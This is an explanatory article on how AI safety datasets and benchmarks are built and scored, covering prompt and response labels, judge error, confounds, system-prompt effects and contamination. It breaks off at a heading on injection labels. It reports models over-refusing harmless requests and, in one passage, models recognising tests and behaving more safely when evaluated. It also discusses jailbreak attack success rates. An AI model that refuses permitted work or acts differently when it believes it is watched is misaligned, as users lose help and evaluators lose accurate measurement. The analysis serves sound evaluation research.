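# Prompt-only and prompt-response datasets in AI safety evaluation, and their confounds

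## What a safety dataset contains and what a confound is

An AI safety dataset is a collection of texts that researchers use to check how a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) handles requests that call for care, or to build filters that intervene when the model handles them badly. Most of the texts are short requests. Some are innocent, some ask for help with fraud or violence, and some look harmful but are innocent. A dataset may also include answers to those requests, which a person or a model wrote in advance. Whether it includes answers determines what researchers can measure with the data and which incidental features of wording they can mistake for harm.

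### The record and its two uses

Each record in a safety dataset has a prompt, the text a user sends, and may have a response, the text a model sends back. It usually also has a label that gives a verdict on one or both, most often "safe" or "unsafe". The label may come from human annotators, another model, or the source of the prompt. A prompt-only dataset stores prompts without responses, so each model under test has to answer them before its responses can be scored. A paired dataset stores prompts with responses, and its labels apply to the response or to the exchange as a whole. Because earlier benchmarks typically stop at prompts or final responses, *TRACE* (2026) adds labels for the working that reasoning models write out before the final answer.

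The more familiar use of such data is to test a target model, the model whose safety is in question. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) consists only of questions written for this purpose, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Inspect Evals, part of the UK government's evaluation library, has an *XSTest* page with a one-line command for running the test. A researcher names a model in the command, and that model produces fresh answers. A judge, which can be a person, a model or a rule, then labels each answer.

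The other use is training or testing the classifiers themselves, including judges and the guard models that companies deploy to filter prompts or responses. This use involves no target model. A response classifier needs a dataset of prompt-response pairs, while a filter that reads only requests needs only prompts. Many guard models classify both prompts and responses, so their training data include both formats. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the guard model in *WILDGUARD* on 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs.

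*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, uses a guard model called Qwen3Guard to label its target models' responses. Any quirk a guard model learned from its training pairs can therefore affect the safety score of a model that had no connection to those pairs.

### Three labels that are easy to run together

Let r be a response drawn from model m given prompt p. The prompt label y(p) is 1 if the request itself asks for something harmful and 0 if not. The response label y(p, r) is 1 if the response, read with its prompt, is harmful and 0 if not. This notation follows *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which illustrates it with a user asking how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers to help if the user is locked out of their own network.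 Another starts listing steps. The prompt label is fixed before any model answers, so it is 1 in both cases. The response label is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

y(p, r) depends on the prompt p as well as the response r because the same response can help one person and hurt another. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of the companion chatbot Replika, judges each reply against the message before it, since a framing that supports someone after a minor disclosure may harm them when they are in acute danger.

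Prompt harm and response harm can occur in any combination. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) names the most important ones: "persistence" when a harmful prompt gets a harmful response, "successful reduction" when a harmful prompt gets a safe response, and "drift" when a harmless prompt gets a harmful response. Some definitions of response harm largely exclude drift. For example, Mishra and colleagues set their response label to 1 when the response complies with a malicious intent. The broader definition of y(p, r) includes drift.

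Refusal is also labeled separately, according to whether the response declines the request or carries it out. Rao and colleagues show why this needs its own label with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A model might explain how to do it, or it might misread "kill" and say that it cannot give instructions for acts of violence. Neither response hurts anyone, so y(p, r) is 0 for both, and a dataset that records only harm would not show that the second is an over-refusal, meaning a refusal of a harmless request. XSTest pairs the phrase "kill a Python process" with "kill a person", where the same refusal would be correct.

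| Request | Response | Prompt harm y(p) | Response harm y(p, r) | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | Explains how | 0 | 0 | No |
| Kill a Python process | Declines (over-refusal) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Declines | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Lists the steps | 1 | 1 | No |

Rao and colleagues also tested using a harm label in place of a refusal label. They ran Llama-Guard2, a guard model that labels harm but not refusal, on responses to XSTest's questions, and counted every "safe" verdict as a refusal and every "harmful" verdict as compliance. Llama-Guard2 scored 90.8 on response harm but 64.1 on refusal, measured by F1, which runs to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. A crude search for stock refusal phrases scored 71.0 on refusal, and GPT-4, prompted to look for refusals, scored 98.1. When they kept only the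 harmful prompts, Llama-Guard2's refusal score rose to 85.0, as one would expect, because safe answers to harmful prompts are mostly refusals. The substitution is unreliable on harmless prompts, which a test of over-refusal depends on.

Refusal, prompt harm and response harm don't always fit a binary label. XSTest has a partial refusal category for answers that both refuse and comply, such as one that warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. People agree more about whether a model refused than about whether a prompt or response is harmful. When three annotators labelled each item of WildGuard's test set, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on refusal, 0.55 on prompt harm and 0.50 on response harm.

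Part of that disagreement is about policy, because a label y(p) always depends on the policy used to assign it, and policies differ between datasets. Qwen (2025) gave its guard model, Qwen3Guard, a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose rules apply. Users can count controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the prompts in the Aegis dataset, the largest version of the model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Since the model is the same, the most likely explanation is that the two sets of annotators drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

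### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in a dataset but isn't what the label is meant to record. Within the dataset, knowing the feature changes the odds that the label is 1, but if someone edited the text to change only that feature, a careful annotator would keep the same label. For example, suppose most prompts containing the word "kill" in a dataset are harmful. The word then predicts the label in that dataset, but adding it to a question about Python processes doesn't make the question harmful.

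The prompt pool that Mishra and colleagues assembled has a confound between source and label. All 520 prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, have the label malicious, and all 1,224 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary people type whatever they like, have the label benign. A classifier that learned only to tell AdvBench's style from everyday chat would get all 1,744 right, nearly three in ten of the 6,000 prompts, without learning anything about harm. A dataset can have a serious confound even when every label is correct, so checking the labels more carefully doesn't fix the problem.

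A shortcut is a rule that a classifier learns from a confound and that uses the accompanying feature in place of harm. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. If the test data contain the same confound as the training data, a classifier that uses the shortcut gets a high score, and the shortcut can't be detected from that score.

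Dataset builders know about confounds and sometimes design against them. Qwen generated look-alike prompts for its training data, pairing an unsafe request to make a bomb with a safe request to make a cake, so that the verb "make" doesn't predict the label. This deals with confounds in the prompt, p, but in a paired dataset they can also arise in the response. If nearly all the safe responses are refusals, for instance, apologetic phrasing predicts the label as well as harmlessness does, and a classifier could learn to rely on either.

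### How common each construction is

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest historical count, reviews 144 open safety datasets that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 88 consist of chat-style questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions, and 9 of sentence fragments for a model to complete, a format that suited older models. The remaining 23 use other formats. The field was growing fast, with 9 of the datasets dating from 2020 or earlier and 59 from 2024. Evaluation was the only purpose of 112 datasets, while 6 contain examples of good conversations meant only for training.

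The review's format field has four values (chat, multiple choice, autocomplete and other), and "chat" can cover a set of bare questions or a set of questions with answers, so the 88 is not a count of prompt-only datasets. Prompt-only datasets are probably the more common of the two, since most of the datasets exist to evaluate models, but the format count doesn't show by how much.

Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts review, 34 took some or all of their entries from older datasets. Reuse saves work and makes results easier to compare, but it can also copy a confound from an early set of prompts into many later ones. Agreement among those later datasets is then weaker evidence than it looks.

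*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covers 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 89% evaluate on fixed, predefined data, 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges, and 79% rely mainly or wholly on rates of binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. "Fixed data" again includes both prompt-only and prompt-response datasets.

The best source for separate counts of prompts and responses is *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own dataset for Southeast Asian languages with seven earlier benchmarks.

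| Dataset | Prompts | Stored responses |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 200 | 200 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | 1,725 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 852 |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 29,325 | 29,325 |
| XSafety | 28,000 | None |
| MultiJail | 3,150 | None |
| RabakBench | 528 | None |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | 13,830 | 7,810 |

Four of the seven earlier datasets store responses and three store none. Tasawong and colleagues picked these seven for comparison with their own work, so the ratio is not an estimate for the field. A single dataset can contain both kinds of record, so "prompt-only" and "prompt-response" describe individual records rather than datasets. Aegis 2.0 has responses for only 43% of its prompts, and SEA-SafeguardBench has none for one subset of 6,020 prompts.

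A prompt-only dataset can also gain responses over time. XSTest began as a list of questions, and Rao and colleagues later built a version with labelled answers. Qwen's report, which came after that version and generally follows WildGuard's settings for its English tests, includes XSTest among its response-classification tests. Readers therefore have to check whether "we evaluated on XSTest" refers to a test of a chatbot or of a filter.

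### When two scores differ

This matters most when someone compares two numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two equally unsafe systems, each of which complies with exactly half of the harmful prompts. The same judge labels both with 80% accuracy on each, yet its labels give an average attack success rate of 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other.

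The arithmetic is short. Let α be the true share of harmful prompts on which a system gives in. The judge correctly flags some fraction of the real failures (its true positive rate, TPR) and wrongly flags some fraction of the safe responses (its false positive rate, FPR), so that

expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If two systems both have a true failure rate α of 0.5, a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first will report a failure rate of 0.46. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second, it will report 0.60. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it misses more failures on the first and raises more false alarms on the second, perhaps because the two systems write in different styles. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't reflect a difference in safety, even though the prompts, the judge and its accuracy were the same for both.

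Stored responses remove that problem, since two guard models tested on the same prompt-response dataset read identical text. But they create another, because the guard with the higher score may be the one that relied more on a confound.

In measurement theory, a construct is the attribute that a score should capture. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) warns that a score loses construct validity when it no longer tracks its construct, even if the number looks stable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that researchers state the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference between models. For safety datasets, this means identifying what must stay fixed in any comparison for a difference in score to mean a difference in safety, however the dataset was constructed.

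## How a prompt-only benchmark turns prompts into a score

A prompt-only benchmark fixes the prompts and little else. Whoever runs it chooses what other instructions to give the target model, how many responses to collect, and which judge labels them. Two groups can therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either making a mistake.

### From prompts to a rate

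For a benchmark of n harmful prompts p₁, …, pₙ, the usual score is

score = (1/n) × Σ J(pᵢ, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the target model's response to pᵢ, and J is the judge's verdict on it, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. J estimates the response label y(p, r) and can be wrong. Researchers call the score the harmful-response rate or, when the prompts are attempts to break a model's safeguards, the attack success rate. With harmless prompts, J usually indicates whether the model refused, and the score is an over-refusal rate.

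Prompts can be written by people, generated from templates or written by models. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 datasets and counted 70 as hand-written, mostly by the datasets' own creators, and 26 as template-based, meaning that a program fills the gaps in stock sentences. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes how the researchers built AdvBench by writing 50 harmful instructions, then repeatedly showing five of them to an uncensored model and asking for ten more. AILuminate, a much larger benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, used several outside suppliers. MLCommons now lists over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public and half hidden. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the usual pipeline of prompts, recorded responses and evaluator models.

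Next, the target model answers the prompts. A language model picks each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely word. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant choice in safety testing, although chatbots in ordinary use don't run at that setting.

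Temperature and the number of responses sampled per prompt both affect the verdicts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that decisions on the same prompt flipped between runs at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single response agreed with the verdict from several responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and the paper recommends at least three responses per prompt. Flips in opposite directions partly cancel in an overall rate, so the average is less affected than the verdict on any one prompt. But a test at temperature 0 can entirely miss a harmful answer that a model gives one time in twenty, and a model with many users would give that answer often.

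After the judge labels the responses, the benchmark reports a rate, and the number of prompts limits its precision. Public safety sets commonly have 100 to 500 prompts. In Beyer and colleagues' worked example, 75 of 150 prompts succeed, giving a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, which doesn't account for errors in sampling or judging. The same success rate on 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's hidden test, would have a margin of less than one percentage point on either side. Some projects then combine several rates. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one number, which, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, people commonly read as a measurement of the model's safety.

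### What new responses buy and what they cost

The main advantage of a prompt-only benchmark is that its score describes the model being evaluated. XSTest's questions date from 2023, but *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) could still use them in October 2026 to test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stored responses from 2023 would show how that year's models wrote. A prompt-only dataset also contains no generated responses, so a generator's writing habits can't be confounded with the dataset's labels.

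A prompt-only dataset contains no responses for a response classifier to label, so WildGuard had to add labelled responses to XSTest before testing such classifiers on it.

A prompt-only dataset also doesn't include the responses behind a score. If two groups disagree about a published failure rate, they need those responses to settle it. If the first group didn't release them, rerunning the prompts may produce different responses, and a rerun is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. Researchers who study judges avoid this problem by saving one set of responses and scoring it several times, so in effect they build a prompt-response dataset first.

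### System prompts move the threshold for refusing

Most deployed models work under a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message. A benchmark of user requests doesn't specify those instructions, even though they affect how often the model refuses. A refusal rate also doesn't show whether the instructions make the model better at recognising which requests to refuse.

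Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses (its hits) and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses (its false alarms). Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1. Discriminability, d′, is higher when the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, is lower when the model is more inclined to refuse requests of either kind.

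Suppose a model refuses 84.1% of harmful prompts and 15.9% of safe ones. The table shows two ways the share of harmful prompts it fails to refuse could fall from 15.9% to 6.7%.

| | Refuses unsafe (H) | Refuses safe (FA) | d′ | c | Failure rate on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 | 15.9% |
| Readier to refuse | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2.0 | −0.5 | 6.7% |
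| Better at telling requests apart | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0 | 0 | 6.7% |

A benchmark made up only of harmful prompts gives both changed models the same score, even though one of them now refuses nearly twice as many harmless requests as it did before.

For their experiment, Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of detail, with three wordings per level. They tested 13 models, using the same user requests throughout. The refusal analysis used XSTest and HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests that most of the studies of judges also use.

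The priority in the system prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion (c) than on discriminability (d′). Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares the variation an influence accounts for with the variation left unexplained, was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′. The average c was 0.553 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 under prompts that favoured refusing, and all 13 models had a lower c under the prompts that favoured refusing. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 against 2.41). The models differed greatly in d′, with a partial eta squared of 0.914, so discriminability looks much more like a property of the model than of its instructions.

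If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the averages in the study, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. An eight-point difference in benchmark score between two models could easily come from their system prompts.

The three commercial models answered only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each, against 850 for each of the ten open models, so their d′ values aren't directly comparable with the others. But when Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the system prompt still affected c more than d′ (0.215 against 0.060). A bigger problem is that the analysis counts everything except a refusal as a non-refusal, including clarifying questions, which made up 47.4% of all responses under the system prompts that favoured clarification. A model that stops refusing a harmful request and instead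 asks what the user has in mind therefore appears more permissive, even though it hasn't complied.

Less visible settings also affect the score. Beyer and colleagues ran one fixed attack against Llama-3.1-8B and varied details such as the chat template and numerical precision. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, and was 47% in a run without one.

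### Rewording the judge's instructions

The judge is usually another language model with written instructions, which papers tend to treat as a technical detail. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much these instructions matter. Six models each responded once to each of HarmBench's 400 requests, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled every response under 12 versions of its instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in whether the judge assessed the response claim by claim or as a whole, in whether it was given an expert persona, and in surface wording.

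| Target model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The responses never changed, so each model's entire range comes from the judging, and most of it comes from surface wording. Among versions with the same structure and persona setting, rewording alone moved DeepSeek V3's rate by up to 20.1 points.

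The models' ranking changed less across versions than their harmful rates did. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version, but some models with similar rates changed places. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

The instability is concentrated in copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't move at all. Weighted by the number of requests, copyright could shift the overall rate by about 10 points, and the other six categories together by less than 3. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about whether a paraphrase of protected text counts as harm, a policy question that the shared definition left open. Zhang had no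 human labels, so we can't tell from the study which version is right.

Changing the judge model produces similar disagreement. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses and found that the gap between them differed by up to 24% across four target models, even though all four derived from Mistral 7B. Over-refusal seems easier to judge. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' over-refusal rates correlated almost perfectly across models and benchmarks (r = 0.990), while their harmful-compliance rates correlated weakly (r = 0.356). Some of that weakness may be statistical, because correlations shrink when the values are close together. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-compliance rate, for example, was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. That gap is small in absolute terms but still a tenfold difference, mostly because the judges classified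 answers with partial disclaimers or indirect help differently.

### Judges on unfamiliar responses

Developers validate judges against human labels and often report high agreement, but that agreement is established only for the kind of response in the validation set. Prompt-only benchmarks are prone to distribution shift, meaning that the responses a judge scores in use differ from those it was validated on. Each new target model writes differently, and tone and format affect judges' scores.

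*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against 6,642 human labels, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from hired annotators. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches add up to 6,642.) Four open models generated the responses to 100 HarmBench requests, some plain and some altered by attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many judges scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's own judge was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold didn't help. One judge's AUC, which measures how well it ranks harmful responses above harmless ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

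These figures cover only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so they leave out the plain refusals that are easy to label correctly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals. A judge that labels all of those correctly and guesses on the other 100 would be about 95% accurate overall. But the reported failure rate would depend almost entirely on those 100, so high overall accuracy doesn't make that rate reliable. Of the responses StrongREJECT flagged, the annotators considered only 1,437, or 22%, harmful, even though they counted any response that tried to comply, including those whose instructions wouldn't work. A stricter standard would have left even fewer.

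The paper proposes several corrections. One is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This removes false alarms but does nothing about failures the judge missed. In the notation used earlier for the two equally unsafe systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, precision × score equals TPR × α, which is lower than the true rate α whenever the judge misses anything. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a correction for both kinds of error:

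α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's TPR and FPR | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Reported score | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Score × precision | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Correction for both errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Multiplying by precision halves the false gap between the two systems, and correcting for both errors closes it. The full correction needs human labels for some of the responses the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left those responses out because labelling them would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. The correction also needs separate error estimates for each target model, since the rates differ between models. Beyer and colleagues suggest hand-checking about 100 examples for every new attack or defence. This is feasible, but with 100 labels, an estimated error rate near 50% has a margin of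 error of about ±10 percentage points.

Another proposal is to require several flagged responses to a prompt before declaring a failure, instead of one. This matters most when a test samples many responses per prompt, because every extra response is another chance of a false alarm. The researchers also released ReliableBench, which keeps only the 41 requests that judges handle most consistently and raises their average accuracy to 70%. A score on it is easier to trust, but the benchmark covers less, and the requests it drops may include subtle but important harms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

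### Repetition, trigger words and formatting

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark only measures what its prompts cover. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were near-identical to others in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The way AdvBench was made probably contributed to this repetition, because a model that is shown five examples and asked to write ten more tends to imitate them.

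Duplicates make a score look more precise than it is. If 520 prompts fell into groups of four, and a model treated all four prompts in each group alike, the benchmark would provide only 130 independent observations. At a failure rate of 50%, the margin of error would rise from about 4 percentage points to about 9. Duplicates also give extra weight to the requests that recur. *JailbreakBench* (2024) avoids this by making each of its 100 harmful requests distinct, though it takes 18% of them from AdvBench.

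AdvBench's prompts also tend to name the harm openly, with words like "hack", "bomb" and "steal". A model could refuse because it understands the request or because it reacts to the word, and testing only openly worded harmful prompts can't show which. The available evidence suggests that both play a part. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared public prompts with and without such words and found that harmful content predicted refusal more strongly than trigger words did (coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20), though a coefficient of 2.20 still means about nine times the odds of refusal. JailbreakBench pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, partly to catch models that refuse on keywords. Researchers can also use both kinds of prompt to calculate d′ and c.

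Formatting requests seem to make models look less safe than they are, whereas trigger words may make them look safer. Many benchmark prompts ask for harmful content in a particular form, such as a list, which ordinary users also request for harmless content. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models' responses to 2,134 prompts from seven benchmarks, with and without the formatting request. The original prompts produced more failures in 32 of the 36 models, and the effect appeared in all seven benchmarks. It was largest among Mistral's models, while some Llama and Gemma models showed little of it or the reverse.

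Xiao and colleagues conclude that published failure rates are inflated, because they exceed the rate for the harmful intent alone. Whether that counts as inflation depends on what the benchmark is for. People who want something harmful also ask for it in a particular form, so the original wording may be the more realistic test. Removing that wording can also change the request. A bare noun phrase doesn't specify a task, and a model might respond with a harmless definition. However, the effect also appeared in a separate controlled experiment with synthetic formatting requests, which makes it less likely that the editing alone explains it. The effect also complicates comparisons between benchmarks, since a model can do worse on one than on another partly because more of its prompts request lists.

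### Classifiers that recognise the source

Researchers also use prompts to train filters that read only the request. They often build the training set by combining several public datasets, which creates a larger version of the confound between source and label described earlier for AdvBench and Chatbot Arena.

Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the prompts and holds back a random fifth at a time for testing, so the classifier has always seen other prompts from the same sources. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all but one dataset and tests on the one left out.

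| Underlying model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four look nearly perfect on the ordinary test, which hides how much they differ. Accuracy on individual datasets varied even more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 42.8% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. HarmBench's many copyright requests may be one reason, since they resemble ordinary requests more than the blatant attacks in the training data.

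The classifier could easily have scored well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source with 96.6% accuracy, and in 11 of the datasets every prompt has the same label, so knowing the source is enough to know the label. But this doesn't fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 points across five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed 14 features that had behaved like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of some kind of attack, which would make the test harder even for a classifier that uses no shortcuts. Seven standard methods for helping classifiers generalise to new sources failed to close the gap. The leave-one-dataset-out figure is still the better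 guide for choosing a filter, because the prompts a filter receives in use won't come from the training datasets.

### After the prompts are published

The people and programs that collect training data can access any public benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks are soon copied into code repositories, forums and derivative datasets, and are then hard for developers to filter out. Even benchmarks with restricted access can leak indirectly, for instance when one model is trained on another's output.

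When a knowledge test leaks into training data, the leak reveals the answers and raises the score. The effect of leaked safety prompts depends on how they are used in training. A model doesn't learn to refuse a harmful prompt just by seeing it, but it does learn to refuse that prompt and similar ones if developers include it in safety training. Beyer and colleagues found that a model trained to resist attacks looks more robust when it is tested on the dataset used in that training or a similar one.

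*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models from seven organisations and reports a performance drop of 57.2% on new prompts compared with prompts from public benchmarks. It suggests contamination as a possible cause, but the new prompts might also have been harder. Separating these explanations requires public and unseen prompts of equal difficulty, which AILuminate comes close to providing. MLCommons collected more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. If the split was random, a model that does better on the public set has probably benefited from those prompts being public.

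Models can also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested, even if they have never seen the prompt before. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews studies in which models that mentioned a test in their written reasoning refused more often and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers changed how often models complied with harmful requests by altering the internal representations linked to this awareness, which suggests that the awareness itself affects compliance.

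The size of the effect varies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models, 24 of which could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. Changing the framing of HarmBench prompts made a statistically significant difference in 21 of 140 comparisons, where about 7 would be expected by chance at an uncorrected 5% threshold. The largest change was a 30-point rise in compliance. An average across models would hide the few large effects. Keeping prompts secret doesn't stop models from recognising a test, because a prompt they have never seen can still look like one.

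## Why a harmful prompt does not imply a harmful response

Prompt labels take less work than response labels because researchers can assign them once and reuse them for every model. This is a reason to use the prompt label y(p) in place of the response label y(p, r). A filter that rejects harmful prompts before the model answers relies on this substitution, as would a dataset builder who marked every response to a harmful prompt as unsafe. Two studies from 2026 have labels for both the prompts and the responses of the same exchanges, so their data can be used to check how often the substitution fails.

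### Seven models, the same prompts

Mishra and colleagues gave their 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt once. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, labeled each response by whether it complied with a malicious intent. The researchers dropped 56 pairs without a clear verdict, leaving 41,944. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 1,535 responses (3.66%) were labeled harmful. The prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of the pairs.

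Two people tossing coins would also agree about half the time, so researchers usually report agreement with a correction for chance. The commonest is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other but kept their totals. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this corpus,

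pₑ = 0.530 × 0.0366 + 0.470 × 0.9634 ≈ 0.472

κ = (0.505 − 0.472) / (1 − 0.472) ≈ 0.06

The prompt label is a better guide to the response than the near-zero kappa of 0.06 suggests, for a reason that has little to do with language models.

### How far rarity alone lowers kappa

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as how often raters agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine in which two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because both passed nearly every dog. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. The effect is even stronger in a table from *Observer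 agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), where two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases but kappa is slightly negative.

In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 53% of prompts are labeled malicious but less than 4% of responses are labeled harmful, so the two labels must disagree for most malicious prompts. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, agreement would have been only 50.7% and kappa 0.065. The observed values are close to these maximums.

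The published totals imply that about 1,485 of the 1,535 harmful responses followed malicious prompts and about 50 followed benign ones. But a malicious prompt did not usually lead to a harmful response, since about 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe.

That 93% is a better summary than the 50.46%, which mostly reflects the mix of prompts. If the pool had been 10% malicious instead of 53%, and every model had failed at the same rates, agreement would have been about 90%. The paper also reports prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which has the same ceiling problem because it is twice the observed agreement minus 1.

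### Labels for injection

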